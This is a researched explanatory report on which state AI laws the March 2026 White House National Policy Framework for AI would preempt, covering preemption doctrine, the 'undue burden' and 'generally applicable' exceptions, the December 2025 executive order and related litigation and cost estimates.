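# Which state AI laws would the March 2026 White House framework preempt?

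## The framework and how federal law displaces state law

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (the framework), four pages of recommendations to Congress on AI legislation. In the last of its seven parts, the White House urges Congress to override some of the AI laws that states have passed. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law preemption.

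Congress had passed no general AI statute by March 2026, but several states had written their own. Colorado's act, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, targeted discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as lending, admissions and hiring. In 2025 New York passed the RAISE Act and California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The White House named no state law in the framework. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) speculates that the White House may have had Colorado's act in mind.

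Most of the framework covers subjects other than preemption. Part I concerns children and would have Congress require age checks and safety features on AI services that minors are likely to use. Part II covers electricity bills, data centers and AI-enabled scams. Part III deals with copyright and digital copies of people's voices and faces, and Part IV with government pressure on AI companies over content. In Part V, the White House proposes "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI products under looser rules, and advises against creating a new federal AI regulator. Part VI covers job training. DLA Piper's lawyers noted that the framework begins with family and consumer topics and ends with preemption, a harder structural question. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, suggested that the White House may have put child safety first partly to soften the preemption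 proposal.

The framework has no legal force. CSET described it as a non-binding list of recommendations that does not instruct even federal agencies. Congress would have to turn the recommendations into legislation and enact it before they could preempt any state law. DLA Piper expected that to take several bills, each with its own committee review, debate and votes, in an election year. A claim that the framework "would preempt" a state statute is therefore about a hypothetical act of Congress that copied the framework's wording.

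### The text on state laws

The White House's central recommendation in Part VII is that "Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" to create a "minimally burdensome national standard" and "not fifty discordant ones." It does not define an undue burden or specify who would decide whether a law imposes one.

The framework lists exceptions to preemption. States would keep their "traditional police powers", meaning their inherent authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare, and could still enforce "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users." A law of general applicability is, roughly, one that does not single out AI. An ordinary fraud statute is a clear example, but lawyers disagree about harder cases. The White House says these laws include "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers." States would also keep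 their zoning laws, so they could still decide "the placement of AI infrastructure", chiefly data centers. They would also keep the rules for their own use of AI, both in what they buy and in services "like law enforcement and public education."

The White House then turns to what states should not do. It begins with a broad principle: state laws should stay out of "areas better suited to the Federal Government" and should not cut against the national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance." Three prohibitions give this some content:

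- States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", on the ground that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.
- States should not "unduly burden Americans' use of AI" for any activity "that would be lawful if performed without AI."
- States should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers" when someone else breaks the law using their models. If a customer used a model to commit fraud, for instance, the state could pursue the customer but could not punish the company that built the model.

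Only the prohibition about use contains the word "unduly". On a literal reading, a state law that regulates AI development or penalizes developers for what others do would therefore be preempted however light its burden. The White House also gave no rule for cases where an exception and a prohibition overlap. For example, a state might sue an AI developer under its ordinary negligence law because a customer used the model to commit a crime. The suit would fall under the exception for laws of general applicability, since negligence law applies to everyone, but it would also penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct. Congress would have to decide whether the exception or the prohibition controls.

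A separate clause on state law appears in Part I, where the White House advises Congress not to stop states from enforcing "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, "even where such material is generated by AI." This plainly protects existing criminal bans when someone violates them using AI. It is much less clear whether the clause protects statutes written specifically for AI, such as safety rules for chatbots that talk to minors, because they are not obviously "generally applicable". Part III, on digital replicas, has no equivalent clause. CSET's analysts pointed out this gap because many states already regulate deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people).

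### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. How much state law a given federal statute displaces depends on what Congress intended. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, sets out the main rules.

Preemption can be express or implied. It is express when a clause in the federal statute says which state laws the statute displaces, and courts then mostly interpret that clause. It is implied when no such clause covers the state law in question, but the statute's structure and purpose show that Congress meant to displace that law.

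Courts recognize two main forms of implied preemption, and Justia's *Concurrent Federal and State Jurisdiction* quotes the Supreme Court's definitions of both. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is "so pervasive" that Congress must have left no room for the states to add to it. LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* gives immigration as its example. Conflict preemption applies where nobody can obey both the state and the federal law. For example, if a federal act required chatbot companies to keep conversation logs for a year and a state required them to delete the logs after a month, the state rule would be preempted. Conflict preemption also applies where a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could comply with both laws.

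This second sort of conflict often depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required AI services to check users' ages by asking a parent to confirm. If that rule were a floor, a state could go further and demand an identity document, but if it were a ceiling, the state could not, because Congress would have settled how much checking is enough. Adkins and colleagues list the federal ceiling among the ways a statute can displace state law without naming it. The framework's phrase "minimally burdensome national standard" reads most naturally as a request for a ceiling, because a floor would let every state add its own requirements and so bring back the fifty discordant standards.

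Implied preemption could also displace state laws that the framework's exceptions are meant to protect. In a statute, those exceptions would probably appear as a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the act leaves in force. Such a clause helps the states but does not always prevent implied preemption. An earlier edition of the primer, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), warned Congress that courts may find implied preemption of state laws that fall outside an act's preemption clause. The Supreme Court did so in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The federal car-safety statute had a savings clause for injury suits, and the Court accepted that the statute's express preemption clause did not cover a suit over a missing airbag. The Court still rejected the suit because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices,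 and a state-law duty to install airbags would have removed that choice.

States could invoke the presumption against preemption to defend their laws. When a state legislates within its historic police powers, courts have often assumed that Congress did not mean to override it unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". Most consumer-protection and child-safety laws fall within those powers. But the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it declined to use it for a statute with an express preemption clause, and an act that followed the framework would almost certainly have one. The states would then have to rely on the wording of the act's exceptions.

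Congress's power to preempt state law is also limited. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that a federal provision preempts state law only if it regulates private parties. Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass certain laws. The framework's prohibitions take roughly that form, since each is an instruction about what states may do. CSET's analysts also suspected that the White House would like Congress to bar states from regulating these areas without regulating them itself. A bill that only barred state regulation might be open to challenge under *Murphy*. A bill that gave AI developers a federal right to build models free of state regulation would probably be easier to defend, because such a right belongs to private parties. CSET expected some states to sue in any case if Congress enacted a version of the framework's preemption section.

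Preemption requires federal law, and a White House recommendation is not law. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, and by extension the regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. A president can propose a statute, sign one, or direct the agencies that carry it out, but cannot cancel a state law by announcing a policy against it.

### From the moratorium to the framework

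The White House turned to a recommendation after more direct attempts had failed. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use the budget bill, the "Big Beautiful Bill", to impose what the law firm Pillsbury described as a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. The Senate voted the moratorium down 99–1 in July 2025, according to a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom.

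Despite the lopsided vote, supporters tried again within months through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. That attempt also failed (Ropes & Gray, *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order*, 2025). According to CSET, the failed attempts at a moratorium included denying some federal funds to states that enforced their AI laws. In November President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a draft executive order leaked the same month.

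Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists three complaints about state AI laws: they create a patchwork of fifty regimes that is especially hard on start-ups, some push developers to build "ideological bias" into models, and some reach beyond the state's borders. Colorado's act was the only statute Trump singled out. He also called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase the framework repeated three months later.

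The framework comes from Section 8 of the order, in which Trump told two advisers to prepare a "legislative recommendation" for a uniform federal policy that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Institute for Law & AI identifies them as David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House science office. Trump also told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

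The advisers changed some of these limits in the framework. They kept the exception for government use of AI mostly intact. They replaced infrastructure with zoning, which is narrower because a state can regulate a data center's water or power use without regulating where it is built. The largest change concerns children. Section 8 protects "State AI laws" on child safety, which include statutes written specifically for AI. The framework protects "generally applicable" laws, a phrase that probably does not cover all of the same statutes. But the framework also adds a broad exception for police powers and laws of general applicability that Section 8 does not contain, though the order did leave room for "other topics".

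### What the order's other tasks produced

Besides calling for the legislative recommendation, Trump's order directed agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws "until such a national standard exists". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the order "itself does not preempt any state laws." Its effect on those laws depended on what the agencies could do, and most of them were slow.

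The Justice Department acted first. The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The memorandum creating it, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), is dated 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline. In April, the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In August, it filed a statement supporting xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In November, the department formed another AI task force with a different role, coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice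 Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Jung reported on 22 June that Commerce had still not published the evaluation.

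That delay held up later steps in the order. Commerce was also supposed to issue a notice by 11 March denying states with onerous laws the part of their federal broadband money not meant for building networks. The notice relied on the missing list, and it too had not appeared by 22 June. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications networks, had to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. Its deadline was 90 days after Commerce identified the onerous laws, so in June the 90 days had not begun. Trump also asked every agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants, but set no deadline.

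The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, also had until 11 March to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. It missed that deadline and released a proposed statement on 1 July (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Public comments closed at the end of July, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026). The statement was still a proposal on 3 August. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urged the commission to withdraw it.

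Even if the agencies had met their deadlines, they would have had trouble displacing state law as broadly as a statute can. Jung explained that a lawsuit can target only one state law at a time, and that the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional. In Colorado the department also had a private company to bring the case, and he expected the department to struggle more when suing alone. He therefore read the framework as a change of strategy in which the administration turned to Congress, the only branch that can preempt state law broadly.

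Congress was slow too. Its members produced several drafts after March, but in June Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that federal legislation had stalled while states pressed ahead with narrower bills on chatbots and children, AI in employment, and catastrophic risk. On 1 December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, announced a survey of the year. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, presented it as evidence that state regulation was still growing.

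The framework by itself changed nothing for anyone subject to these laws. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) told companies that existing state laws remain operative unless Congress acts. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) had given the same advice about the December order, adding that a state law can also lose its force through a court ruling. A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's act in April 2026.

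## Undue burden

The White House's undefined test of "undue burdens" would be unusual in a preemption statute. Congress usually defines preemption by subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 displaced state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and the statute on medical devices displaced state requirements "different from" the federal ones (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). A judge can apply clauses like these by looking at what a state law covers, but to apply "undue", the judge has to decide how much of a burden the law imposes and how much is too much. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that the phrase has no established meaning in federal preemption law. The White House took it from a different constitutional doctrine.

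### Where the phrase comes from

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this rule, states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or place undue burdens on interstate commerce. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* concludes that none of the significant state AI laws discriminates in this way, so a challenger would have to rely mainly on the ban on undue burdens.

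The usual test for burdens comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). A company grew high-quality cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and trucked them 31 miles to its packing sheds in Blythe, California. An Arizona official ordered it to pack the melons before they left the state, so that buyers would know they came from Arizona. To obey, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000.

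The Court said that courts should uphold an evenhanded state law with a legitimate local purpose and only incidental effects on interstate commerce unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." How much burden a court will tolerate depends on how important the state's interest is and whether the state could have served it with less effect on interstate business. Arizona lost because it mainly wanted other Arizona growers to share in the reputation of one company's melons. The Court suggested that a more compelling interest might have justified a similar burden.

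The Court made this test harder to use in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, including pigs raised in other states. Pork producers estimated the cost at $290 million to $348 million. The Court upheld the law, but the Justices disagreed about why.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) reports that five Justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and a different group of six wanted to keep *Pike* balancing. The producers still lost, because five Justices voted against them for different reasons. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan accepted *Pike* but saw no substantial burden, since producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling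 there. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought a court could not meaningfully weigh producers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty.

*Pike* therefore survives, but the Congressional Research Service expected that courts would now weigh a law's burdens against its benefits only if challengers alleged discrimination. If so, and if state AI laws do not discriminate, few would fail the test today. Even supporters of a national market have disliked *Pike*. National Review (2023) called it vague and standardless, and regretted that the Court had not overruled it.

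An act of Congress that only copied the *Pike* test would preempt little that courts could not already strike down. Either the White House meant something stricter by "undue", or its central recommendation would accomplish less than its supporters hope.

### What the White House left out

Just Security accepts that Congress could write the *Pike* test into a statute, but objects that the White House borrowed the phrase "undue burden" without the two things that give it meaning in court.

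One difference is what a law must burden. Under *Pike*, it must burden interstate commerce. Under the framework, Just Security argues, it must burden AI development and use, so a law could pass the constitutional test and still be preempted because it slowed the adoption of AI. The framework's text only partly supports this. Its main sentence about undue burdens does not specify what the laws burden. Its prohibition about use mentions "Americans' use of AI" and does not refer to trade between states. The burden test does not cover development. But the White House also justified preemption by the danger of "fifty discordant" standards, which is a complaint about interstate commerce, so a court might read the test as concerning interstate commerce.

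The choice would matter most for state rules on local activity. For example, a law requiring dentists to get a patient's written consent before using AI to read an X-ray would have little effect on interstate commerce, but it would plainly burden the use of AI.

*Pike* also requires a court to consider why the state passed the law, and Just Security finds no comparable offset in the framework. The framework's text indeed never tells anyone to consider a law's benefits, but courts might still do so. A burden can be undue only in comparison with something, and when Congress borrows a phrase from case law, courts often presume that it also borrowed the meaning.

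The White House gave state interests some weight through the exceptions, which protect whole categories of law without any balancing. But if "undue" referred to costs alone, a state whose AI safety law fell outside the exceptions could not save it by proving that it prevented deaths. Even laws within the exceptions might not be safe. *Constitutional Collision*, by the law firm MBHB, reads the bar on unduly burdening AI use as a condition on the states' police powers. On that reading, a state enforcing even an ordinary fraud statute against an AI user would have to show that it was not burdening lawful use too much.

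### Three ways to read it

Congress or a court could give the phrase at least three meanings. One is a balancing test, under which a burden is undue if it outweighs what the law achieves. The history of the phrase supports this reading.

"Undue" could also refer only to the burden's size, so that any burden above a certain size is undue, whatever the law achieves. The White House's wish for a "minimally burdensome" standard supports this reading, because the least burdensome rule does not always have the best balance of costs and benefits.

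"Undue burdens" could instead be a label for whatever the three prohibitions cover. A law that regulated AI development would then count as unduly burdensome for that reason alone, however small its actual burden. The framework's layout gives some support to this reading, since the White House states the general aim before listing the specific prohibitions.

A modest law that Maine passed in 2025 shows how much depends on the choice. It bars businesses from using a chatbot in commerce in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it is not. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, lists the law in its survey *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Maine would probably argue that the consumer protection exception covers the law. If that argument failed, the law would have to pass the burden test.

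Maine's chatbot notice requirement would easily survive a balancing test. A business can comply by adding a sentence to the chat window, and states have long protected consumers from deception. A court following *Ross* might not even reach that test, because the business could show the notice everywhere, show it only in Maine, or stop using the chatbot there.

A cost test would give a less certain result. If Congress preempted only laws with substantial costs, Maine's law would survive, because a company can comply with one sentence in a chat window. If Congress preempted any requirement beyond the national minimum, and that minimum did not include disclosure, Maine's law would be preempted however small its cost.

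A court would also have to decide whether to count Maine's rule alone or together with other states' rules. MultiState's survey shows how those rules differ. California requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Utah requires some licensed professionals to disclose their use of AI at the outset, and others, such as telemarketers, to disclose it only when a customer asks. Each notice costs little to provide, but a company operating nationally also has to track which customers should see which notice.

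If "undue burdens" is only a label, the court would look for a specific prohibition that covers Maine's law. The prohibitions about development and third parties would not apply, because the law does not regulate how anyone builds a model and it punishes a business for its own failure to disclose. The prohibition about use might apply, because a business may lawfully answer customers' questions without AI, and its human staff do not have to announce that they are human. But that prohibition covers only laws that "unduly burden" use, so for any law about AI use, the court would still have to choose between balancing and a cost test.

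### Who would decide

Because the White House opposed a new AI regulator, either the courts or an existing agency would have to decide which burdens are undue.

If Congress enacted the "undue burden" standard without naming an agency to apply it, courts would decide which state laws it preempts, one law at a time. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* defends this slow method for constitutional challenges, on the ground that the answer depends on the particular statute, the burden it imposes and the state's reasons for it.

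xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act included such a challenge. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarizes the complaint. xAI argued that the act failed *Pike* because compliance might force it to retrain its models for the whole country, in return for benefits to Colorado that it considered speculative. The Justice Department based its own complaint in the case entirely on equal protection. It left out the Commerce Clause, although President Trump's December order had told the department's task force to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The weakness of *Pike* claims after *Ross* may be part of the reason.

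Some judges would be reluctant to decide which burdens are undue. In *Ross*, Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett argued that elected officials, not judges, should weigh economic costs against noneconomic benefits. A statute would give judges an instruction from Congress, which they lacked in *Ross*. But if Congress told them only to look for "undue burdens", they would have to make the same comparison that those Justices called unworkable.

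Congress could ask an agency to decide instead. The Commerce Department's overdue list of "onerous" state laws is a rough model. An agency could study many laws at once, collect evidence about costs, and tell companies which laws it considered undue burdens before anyone sued. However, agencies answer to the president, so whether a disclosure rule counts as an undue burden might change with the administration. An administration committed to "global AI dominance" would have an obvious reason to give the costs more weight than the benefits.

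### The case for one national standard

The White House's underlying argument is that a company selling one AI product across the country should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. It describes the state laws as confusing, contradictory and costly, and worries that California and New York will in practice set the rules for everyone. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, make the same point about ordinary businesses that use AI, arguing that a company operating in every state ends up bound by the strictest state's rules. People in other states then get products shaped by legislators they did not elect.

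The argument is most persuasive for small developers. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. They observe that small AI companies often lack the choices open to the pork producers in *Ross*. A farmer can keep a separate herd for California, but a start-up that releases an open model, which anyone can download and adapt, cannot control where people use it. If another company offers a service built on that model in New York, the start-up may come under New York law even if it has never done business there. It could forbid use in New York, but users could easily get around the ban.

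Perault and Ramaswamy add that large companies can divide the work of audits and assessments among hundreds of lawyers, while many start-ups have no lawyer at all. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They also suspect that some safety rules could make products less safe if a small team had to document catastrophic risks instead of fixing everyday faults.

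The number of state laws gives this argument some support, although counts vary by source. For 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 bills and 131 new laws, using July data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws for the full year. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 laws. Its director reported another 109 in 29 states by 1 July 2026 (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026).

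But most of these laws do not regulate AI companies. MultiState examined 136 laws from 2025 and found that only 26 placed duties on private developers or deployers. Most of the others dealt with deepfakes or the government's own use of AI, and some only set up a study committee or permitted testing of self-driving cars. A company's lawyers may still have to read a statute to learn that it does not apply, but reading a statute costs much less than complying with one.

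### What the cost estimates measure

Most of the published cost estimates come from groups that favor preemption or lighter regulation. The largest is CCIA's claim that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. CCIA took a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and credited the entire increase to preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws stayed in force, but in its text CCIA claims only that state laws would slow adoption. For the other $39 billion, CCIA assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20%.

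Crenshaw and Richards estimate that the country could lose 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, had projected that the state's 2024 act would lower productivity there by 1%, and they applied the same decline to the whole country. Colorado had repealed that act by July 2026 (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), and Brennen describes its replacement as much narrower.

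The estimate has a deeper problem as evidence for preemption, because it shows what might happen if every state had Colorado's rules, which would be a uniform national standard. A federal statute with the same requirements would presumably cost about as much. A figure cited by The App Association (2025) has the same problem. It comes from an EU-funded study that puts compliance at about 17% of the total cost of building a regulated AI system, which is the cost of regulation itself, not the extra cost of different rules in different states.

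California's official estimates are more useful because they show the work each business would have to do. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews the state's assessment of new privacy rules, some of which cover automated decisions. State-commissioned economists expected a first risk assessment to take a business 120 hours and cost $6,768. They expected adapting its automated decision systems to cost $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. Rinehart thinks these figures are too low, partly because many small firms would have to hire consultants. But he also calls such estimates notoriously unreliable, and his own ten-year totals for the automated-decision rules range from $18 billion to $210 billion, depending on how many firms must comply and what they pay for the work.

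Crenshaw and Richards say that California's rules will cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, but their figure also includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements. In the official assessment that Rinehart examined, cybersecurity accounted for about $2 billion of roughly $3.4 billion in first-year costs, and the rules on automated decisions for $835 million.

None of these estimates isolates the cost of differences between state laws, which a single standard would remove. Crenshaw and Richards come closest with a survey in which 65% of small businesses were worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local laws. The survey is good evidence of concern, but it does not measure the cost of the conflicts. A representative of The App Association conceded to S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

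### Replies to the patchwork argument

One reply is that companies can adjust their products state by state. In the 1990s a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers then had no practical way to tell New York users from anyone else. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this reasoning is out of date, because online services can now detect a user's location and switch features on or off, and AI companies already adapt their products to different privacy laws. This reply is fairly strong for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers. It is much weaker for the open models that worry Perault and Ramaswamy, because the developer no longer controls a model once other people have downloaded it. In addition, the essay is about what the Constitution forbids when Congress has not acted, and Congress may prefer a uniform rule even where the differences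 between states are lawful and manageable.

Bullock argued in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers or deployers. He called the fear of overregulation speculative but legitimate, since early rules for a new technology can be hard to undo. States have passed many more laws since then, although they often copy one another. Brennen found that most of the 14 chatbot laws passed in the first half of 2026 built on those of California and New York, with Republican-backed bills more likely to add strict age checks and parental oversight. Copying reduces the number of different rules a company has to learn, but it doesn't help a company that mainly objects to how strict California's rule is.

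Just Security replies that the White House offers very little to replace the state laws. By its account, the framework would impose duties on AI developers only for child safety. It proposes no federal rules on discrimination in hiring or lending, AI in medical diagnosis, or safety testing before a model's release. In those areas, differences between states would disappear mainly because there would be no AI-specific rules. The cost of fifty different disclosure notices is a good reason for Congress to require a single notice, so that people in Maine would still know they were talking to a machine. If Congress preempted Maine's law without requiring its own notice, companies would save slightly more, but Maine's consumers would lose the warning.

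## Laws of general applicability

If a state's law fell within the exception for "laws of general applicability," the state would probably not have to defend the burden the law imposes. The White House did not define the phrase, and experts disagree about what it means. Three months before the framework, Charlie Bullock wrote in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) that he was certain only that such a law does not single out AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does not meet even this condition, because it imposes new duties specifically on AI companies.

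Bullock looked for court decisions that would settle the harder cases and found none that clarified them much. He expects years of litigation, with different courts reaching different answers.

### Earlier uses of the phrase

Just Security suspects that the White House borrowed the phrase from cases on religious freedom. Under the First Amendment's Free Exercise Clause, a law that burdens religious practice needs no special justification if it is neutral and generally applicable. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993). Hialeah, Florida, had passed ordinances against animal sacrifice, a practice of the Santeria religion. The city said it wanted to protect public health and prevent cruelty to animals, but the ordinances covered almost no killing except religious sacrifice, so the Court struck them down.

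If courts applied the Free Exercise rule to AI laws, they would look beyond a statute's wording to the conduct it covers in practice. A law that never mentioned AI could still fail the test if it covered conduct involving AI but not similar conduct without it. A neutral law would survive even if it heavily burdened AI companies, because the rule allows incidental burdens. The comparison is imperfect because a law that fails the Free Exercise test can still survive if the government has a strong enough reason for it. The White House framework has no such exception for states, though the word "undue" may allow one.

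Just Security also writes, slightly too strongly, that the phrase has "no pedigree in preemption statutes." ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, preempts state laws that relate to those plans, but its section on preemption, *29 USC 1144*, exempts "any generally applicable criminal law of a State." Congress worried that the broad preemption clause might otherwise block ordinary prosecutions. An Arizona legal guide, *Generally Applicable Criminal Law*, gives the example of a burglar who steals cash from a benefit plan's office.

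Courts have been less willing to apply the exception to criminal laws about what employers owe their workers. In *Cairy v. Superior Court* (1987), the California Court of Appeal considered a statute that used criminal penalties to make employers comply with their pension plans. The court called the statute an attempt to regulate the plans directly, which ERISA would preempt unless the exception applied. In a Massachusetts case about unpaid vacation money, the lower court held that the state's criminal statute fell outside the exception, according to a Justice Department brief. These cases suggest that a state could not make an AI rule generally applicable merely by placing it in its criminal or consumer code.

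### General laws and the airlines

The U.S. Supreme Court has said more about general state laws in cases under the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) concerned fare advertising guidelines that state attorneys general had written together. The guidelines required, for example, that an advertised fare include all taxes and surcharges. The attorneys general said they were only explaining how their ordinary consumer protection statutes applied to airlines, not creating new law.

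Texas argued that Congress had preempted only laws aimed at airlines, not general laws. The Court called this an "utterly irrational loophole" because a state could undo deregulation just as well by applying a general statute to airlines as by passing an airline statute.

Three years later, in *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), the Court treated two kinds of general law differently. American had changed its frequent flyer program and applied the changes to miles that customers had already earned. The customers sued under the Illinois consumer fraud act and for breach of contract. The Court held that federal law preempted the fraud claim, because the Illinois act let the state regulate how airlines market themselves. The contract claim survived, because a court would only be holding American to its own promise.

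In *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), the Supreme Court applied that distinction to a borderline case. Northwest had removed a customer from its frequent flyer program after he contacted it about travel problems, by its count, 24 times in about seven months. He argued that the airline had breached the duty of good faith that Minnesota law reads into contracts. The Court unanimously held that federal law preempted his claim. Minnesota does not let parties opt out of that duty, so the obligation came from the state and not from the airline's promise. The Court also confirmed that judge-made common law can be preempted like a statute.

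The Airline Deregulation Act does not preempt state laws that have only a remote effect on fares. The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) cites the Supreme Court's example of state gambling laws applied to airlines.

The main holding of these cases would not apply to an AI act that followed the framework, because the act would contain the exception for generally applicable laws that Texas asked the Court to read into the airline statute. The cases do show how much depends on whether Congress writes the exception into the text. The airline statute had a savings clause for existing state remedies, left over from before deregulation, and the Court would not let that "relic" override the newer preemption clause. In *Ginsberg*, the Court contrasted this with a boat-safety statute, whose savings clause counted for more because Congress had enacted it together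 with the preemption clause. An AI act would resemble the boat statute because it would also enact both clauses together.

The attorneys general's guidelines also have a likely counterpart in AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025) notes that in 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general advised companies that the state's existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI. Such advice should be safe from preemption. But if an attorney general published a detailed code for selling AI products and enforced it through the general consumer statute, a company could argue, as the airlines did, that the state was really enforcing the code, which singles out AI.

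Suits over a company's own promises look safest from preemption. If a chatbot company told customers it would not train its models on their files and then did, a contract claim would rest on general law and enforce only what the company had promised.

### "Particular laws"

The White House complicated its exception by adding a further phrase: "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers."

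The addition could be read to include AI-specific laws on those three subjects. "Particular" is the ordinary opposite of "general", and the phrase would seem to add nothing if it covered only general laws. President Trump's December order gives this reading some support for children, because its limits on preemption covered AI-specific laws on child safety. The law firm Proskauer's summary also fits this reading, since it describes the exception by subject, as a power to enforce laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

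The White House may instead have been only giving examples of general laws. "Including" normally introduces members of the group just named. This reading doesn't make "particular" redundant, since a law can be narrow in its subject and still neutral about technology. A ban on telemarketing fraud covers one kind of fraud, but it applies equally to a human caller and an AI voice. *Big Headlines, Modest Impact*, from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, takes the narrow view and expects general laws to survive and all other state laws on AI use and development to fall. Just Security expects negligence, product liability and anti-discrimination laws to survive only if states have not amended them to single out AI.

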